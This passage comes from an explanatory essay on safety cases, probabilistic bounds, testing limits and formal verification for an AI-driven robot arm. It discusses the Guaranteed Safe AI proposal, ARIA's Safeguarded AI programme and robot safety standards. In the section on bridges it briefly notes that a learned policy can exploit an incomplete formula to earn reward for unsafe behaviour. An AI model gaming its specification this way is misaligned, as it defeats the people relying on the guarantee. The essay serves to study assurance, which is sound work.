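5. **Working response:** the response to the alarm brings the robot into a safe state.

For a delivery that is already over, the right formula and true predicates are enough to conclude that the delivery was acceptable. The other three premises extend the conclusion to later deliveries. Each premise has a part that an engineer can prove, a part that needs measurements and a part that somebody has to judge:

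| Premise | Proof | Estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right formula | One formula implies another | How often people's verdicts on sample runs agree with the formula | Whether the formula covers every harm that matters |
| True predicates | The program computes the margins correctly from its inputs | How large the camera's errors are | Whether the test scenes include the difficult ones |
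| Adequate model or representative data | The requirement follows from the model | How fast the arm brakes, how far people reach | Whether the model leaves out anything important |
| Timely alarm | The warning distance is sufficient for the stated delays and speeds | How long the delays are | Whether anything could move faster than assumed |
| Working response | The fallback controller keeps the requirement in the model | How often the brakes fail | Whether the final state is safe for the people nearby |

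A proof can therefore support every premise, but it does not by itself establish any of them. Deciding whether the formula is the right one depends most on judgement, and the human studies of specifications give little reason to think that reading a formula is enough to tell. Errors in perception and forecasts are easier to measure, but the bounds hold only for data of the same kind as those used to derive them.

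*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts the remaining doubts about a safety case into four categories, three of which come from Bloomfield and Rushby. Deductiveness doubt concerns gaps in the logic, and evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence. Interior doubt concerns steps that are logically valid but unsound in context. For example, "The arm has stopped, and a stopped arm is safe, so the arm is safe" is valid, but its second premise is false if the arm is holding hot coffee over someone's lap. The fourth category, contextual doubt, concerns changes outside the system, such as the owner buying a second laptop. One way to manage it is to monitor the case's assumptions while the system is in use.

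### How doubts add up

If each of the five premises has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%. This bound is the sum of the five chances and holds however the failures are related. If each chance is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 - 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, when the premises fail independently, and 1% when they always fail together. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related and wants a total of at most 1% has to reduce each premise's chance to 0.2%.

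The 5% is a doubt about the argument. It does not mean that one delivery in twenty goes wrong, because a formula that omits spilled coffee omits it in every delivery. The doubt can still dominate the risk. Suppose the argument, if sound, limits accidents to 1 in 1,000 deliveries. If it is unsound and nothing else limits the accident rate, the chance of an accident in the next delivery could be as high as

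0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051

or about 5%. A tight lid might keep the rate below 1 in 100 even if the argument is unsound. The same calculation then gives about 1.5 in 1,000, so a cheap physical precaution would do more than a tenfold improvement in the original bound.

Redundancy can reduce the chance that a single premise fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on quantitative safety guarantees, gives the standard calculation from fault trees. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². A camera and a touch sensor that each miss one contact in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million. But if a power dip disables both once in 10,000 contacts, the pair fails at least a hundred times as often as calculated.

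The guarantee also weakens as the task gets longer. In a simple example from the same paper, a proof shows that a policy satisfies its specification for n steps of a model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 - ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.00001 and one step per second, this lower bound is 99.995% for a five-second delivery but only 75% for an eight-hour day. The formula assumes that ε is a valid limit at every step, whatever happened before. Somebody has to estimate ε, because a proof inside the model cannot supply it.

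### What testing alone supports

Testing the whole arm, including its monitor and fallback, seems to avoid the need to examine each premise. If the arm damages the laptop with probability p per delivery, and deliveries are independent, the chance of N deliveries without damage is (1 - p)ᴺ. For p = 1/1,000 and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%. A clean record over 3,000 deliveries would be unlikely if p were 1 in 1,000 or higher, so it gives an upper bound on p of about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

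| Claim at 95% confidence | Deliveries needed without a failure | Time at one delivery a minute |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 5.7 years |

A single failure in the 3,000 deliveries would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The engineer would then need about 4,750 deliveries in total, with only that one failure, to support the original claim.

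If a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about three failures per million miles on the same kinds of road. Dalrymple and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that the rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

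These bounds also depend on how testers recognise failures. If they rely on the monitor and it detects only 80% of real failures, 3,000 reports of "satisfied" support a bound of 1 in 800. If the monitor has no predicate for spilled coffee, the reports support no bound on spills.

The trials must be independent and resemble later use. Three thousand deliveries in afternoon light are little evidence of how a robot will handle morning glare. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people may change their behaviour once they are used to a machine, for example by driving more aggressively around autonomous cars. Malicious users also look for inputs that the tests missed. The paper concludes that strong guarantees require a model in addition to tests.

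### Guarantees relative to a world model

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is to equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

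The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, so their guarantee of safety may cover liveness requirements.

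They also rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it succeeded. A version of the mug task could have these positions on their scales:

| Component | Version in the mug task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A probabilistic model of the arm and the people, fully audited by experts | 3 of 5 |
| Safety specification | A temporal formula in which a neural network determines what counts as a laptop | 4 of 7 |
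| Verifier, by testing | A standard set of test deliveries | 2 of 10 |
| Verifier, by proof | A sound bound on the probability of failure in the model | 9 of 10 |

Only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale count as strong guarantees. Even a level 9 verifier can give a misleading result if the neural network fails to recognise the laptop and the world model does not include such errors.

The paper's examples include household robots that clean rooms, bring people things and must ensure that "no harm comes to humans". It outlines a world model with different home layouts, tasks and limits on the robot's behaviour, but does not define harm or specify what the people in the home might do. In its more detailed example of an autonomous car, runtime monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety requirements.

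### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Sceptics object that a proof is about symbols that only approximate the physical machine. They point to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars. Engineers used formal tools to check its software for internal faults, but those checks did not prove that the landing would succeed, because a transistor could have failed or the terrain could have differed from what the engineers expected. Similarly, a proof that the arm's controller always commands a stop in time does not guarantee that a worn brake will stop the arm.

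Sceptics also argue that some harms depend on human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. Even a perfect model needs measurements of the present state, such as where everyone's hands are. A buyer also needs evidence that the arm on the desk matches the one described in the proof, with the same software and no manufacturing defects. Sceptics therefore expect proofs about simplified models over short periods, and doubt that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats will arrive soon.

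Defenders have several replies. Dalrymple and colleagues allow bounds on the probability of harm, so their proposal does not require a failure rate of zero. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Engineers can design a system to be easy to verify, which is simpler than verifying an arbitrary one. Some useful guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain pathogens, are narrow and do not require simulating the human body.

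Defenders often cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. These numbers support the use of models, but they are measured failure rates, not proofs. Sceptics add that design rules for bridges work because the designers want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a structure that follows the rules and still falls down. A learned policy can find such a gap without bad intentions, because training on an incomplete formula can reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but is still unsafe.

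Sceptics also object to replacing certainty with a probability bound. They argue that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is far too high, and that a useful bound would require almost as detailed a model as a proof of zero risk. Their argument is persuasive for catastrophic harm, but much less so for a damaged laptop. An owner could reasonably accept a well-supported bound of one damaged laptop in 1,000 deliveries, and a fairly simple model of braking and camera errors might help to justify it.

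Both sides accept that a proof holds only for its model. They disagree about whether people can build adequate models of open environments, how soon, and how small the remaining doubt must be for a guarantee to be useful.

### Environment modelling as an open problem

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) treat modelling and specification as unsolved research problems. They define verified AI as the goal of designing AI systems that are provably correct with respect to mathematical requirements. Verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. They write that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables the environment model should contain.

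Models often handle unknown behaviour through nondeterminism, which permits a set of behaviours without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people, who are too complex to model both accurately and understandably. Seshia and colleagues warn that it may produce so many false reports of errors that verification becomes useless. Seshia also co-authored Dalrymple's paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the difference is one of emphasis. In the mug task, a person who may do anything can always knock the laptop into the mug, so no controller passes verification. A proof may become possible if the model limits how fast people move, but that limit then needs evidence.

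Seshia and colleagues propose, among other solutions, introspective environment modelling. Software derives the assumptions under which the system satisfies its requirement, preferably ones that a monitor can check efficiently during operation. For the arm, these might include a maximum speed for the laptop and a minimum braking force. The monitor could then warn, before the mug comes too close, that a guarantee no longer applies. In 2017 they considered this feasible in simple cases but said practical use needed more research.

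When a component is hard to specify, one proposal is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, "the mug stays at least 5 cm from the laptop" is easy to state, even though nobody has an exact definition of what a laptop looks like in every image. This makes the formula simpler but doesn't solve the perception problem, because the monitor still has to find the laptop to evaluate the formula.

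### What has been built since

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal analysis of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They identified conditions under which its advice is provably safe, assuming that the aircraft respond as modelled, and found cases in which the advice was unsafe. The proof doesn't cover an aircraft that climbs more slowly than the model assumes, even if its pilot follows the advice.

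Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds, is the largest test of the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues described. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

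ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the Safeguarded AI programme had stopped selecting a separate team to develop specialised AI. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had expected, so he saw less value in funding such a team. ARIA also widened the work on mathematical tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems over the internet.

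In May 2026, Ammann, the new programme director, wrote in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools and made cybersecurity its initial focus. It still plans to cover physical systems such as power grids.

A firewall is better suited to formal proof than a household robot, because much of what it controls is already digital. But ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI progress, the need for earlier results and the faster feedback available in information technology, and it does not present the change as a concession to the sceptics. The change therefore gives little evidence about whether guarantees for robots are achievable.

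In the new plan, Ammann also accepts part of the objection. She writes that as AI takes over more of the work of finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. She also lists as an unsolved problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it applies to the system in question. Making proofs easier to find would therefore help more with showing that the arm's controller meets its stated requirements than with showing that those requirements protect the keyboard.

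### What current standards ask for

Safety standards generally do not require temporal logic, but several of them address the same premises.

**UL 4600** is a safety standard for autonomous products, written mainly for driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or a universal pass mark. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether claims in the safety case still hold during use. If the safety case in the mug example includes the claim that the camera is accurate to 2 cm, an indicator could count how often the camera's reading differs from that of a sensor in the tray by more than 2 cm.

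ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that road vehicles cause without any fault, because their intended function is inadequate. The inadequacy can be a gap in the specification or a limit in performance, so a missing rule about spilled coffee would be as relevant as poor detection of laptops. Developers have to evaluate known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and keep watching for new ones after release.

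ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance for aircraft, which pairs a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify with a monitor and a fallback controller. Assurance then depends on the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch between them. The standard provides an architecture, but developers still have to choose limits that protect people and leave enough time to recover.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people. It permits speed and separation monitoring, among other methods, in which the robot must stay far enough from people to stop before contact. The required distance accounts for the movement of both the person and the robot and for measurement errors.

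Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, the monitor reacts in 0.2 seconds and the robot then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. With 5 cm for sensor error, the distance is:

| Contribution | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|
| Person moves for 0.5 seconds | 80 |
| Robot moves before braking | 10 |
| Robot moves while braking | 7.5 |
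| Sensor error | 5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

The standard also requires an allowance for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The arm could not move at this speed at a desk where somebody sits half a metre away. Another permitted method limits the force and pressure of a collision, which would allow the arm to work closer to people. But even a gentle collision can spill hot coffee, so the risk assessment has to include the mug and its contents. An arm that serves coffee at home is outside the scope of ISO 10218, which covers robots in industrial settings.
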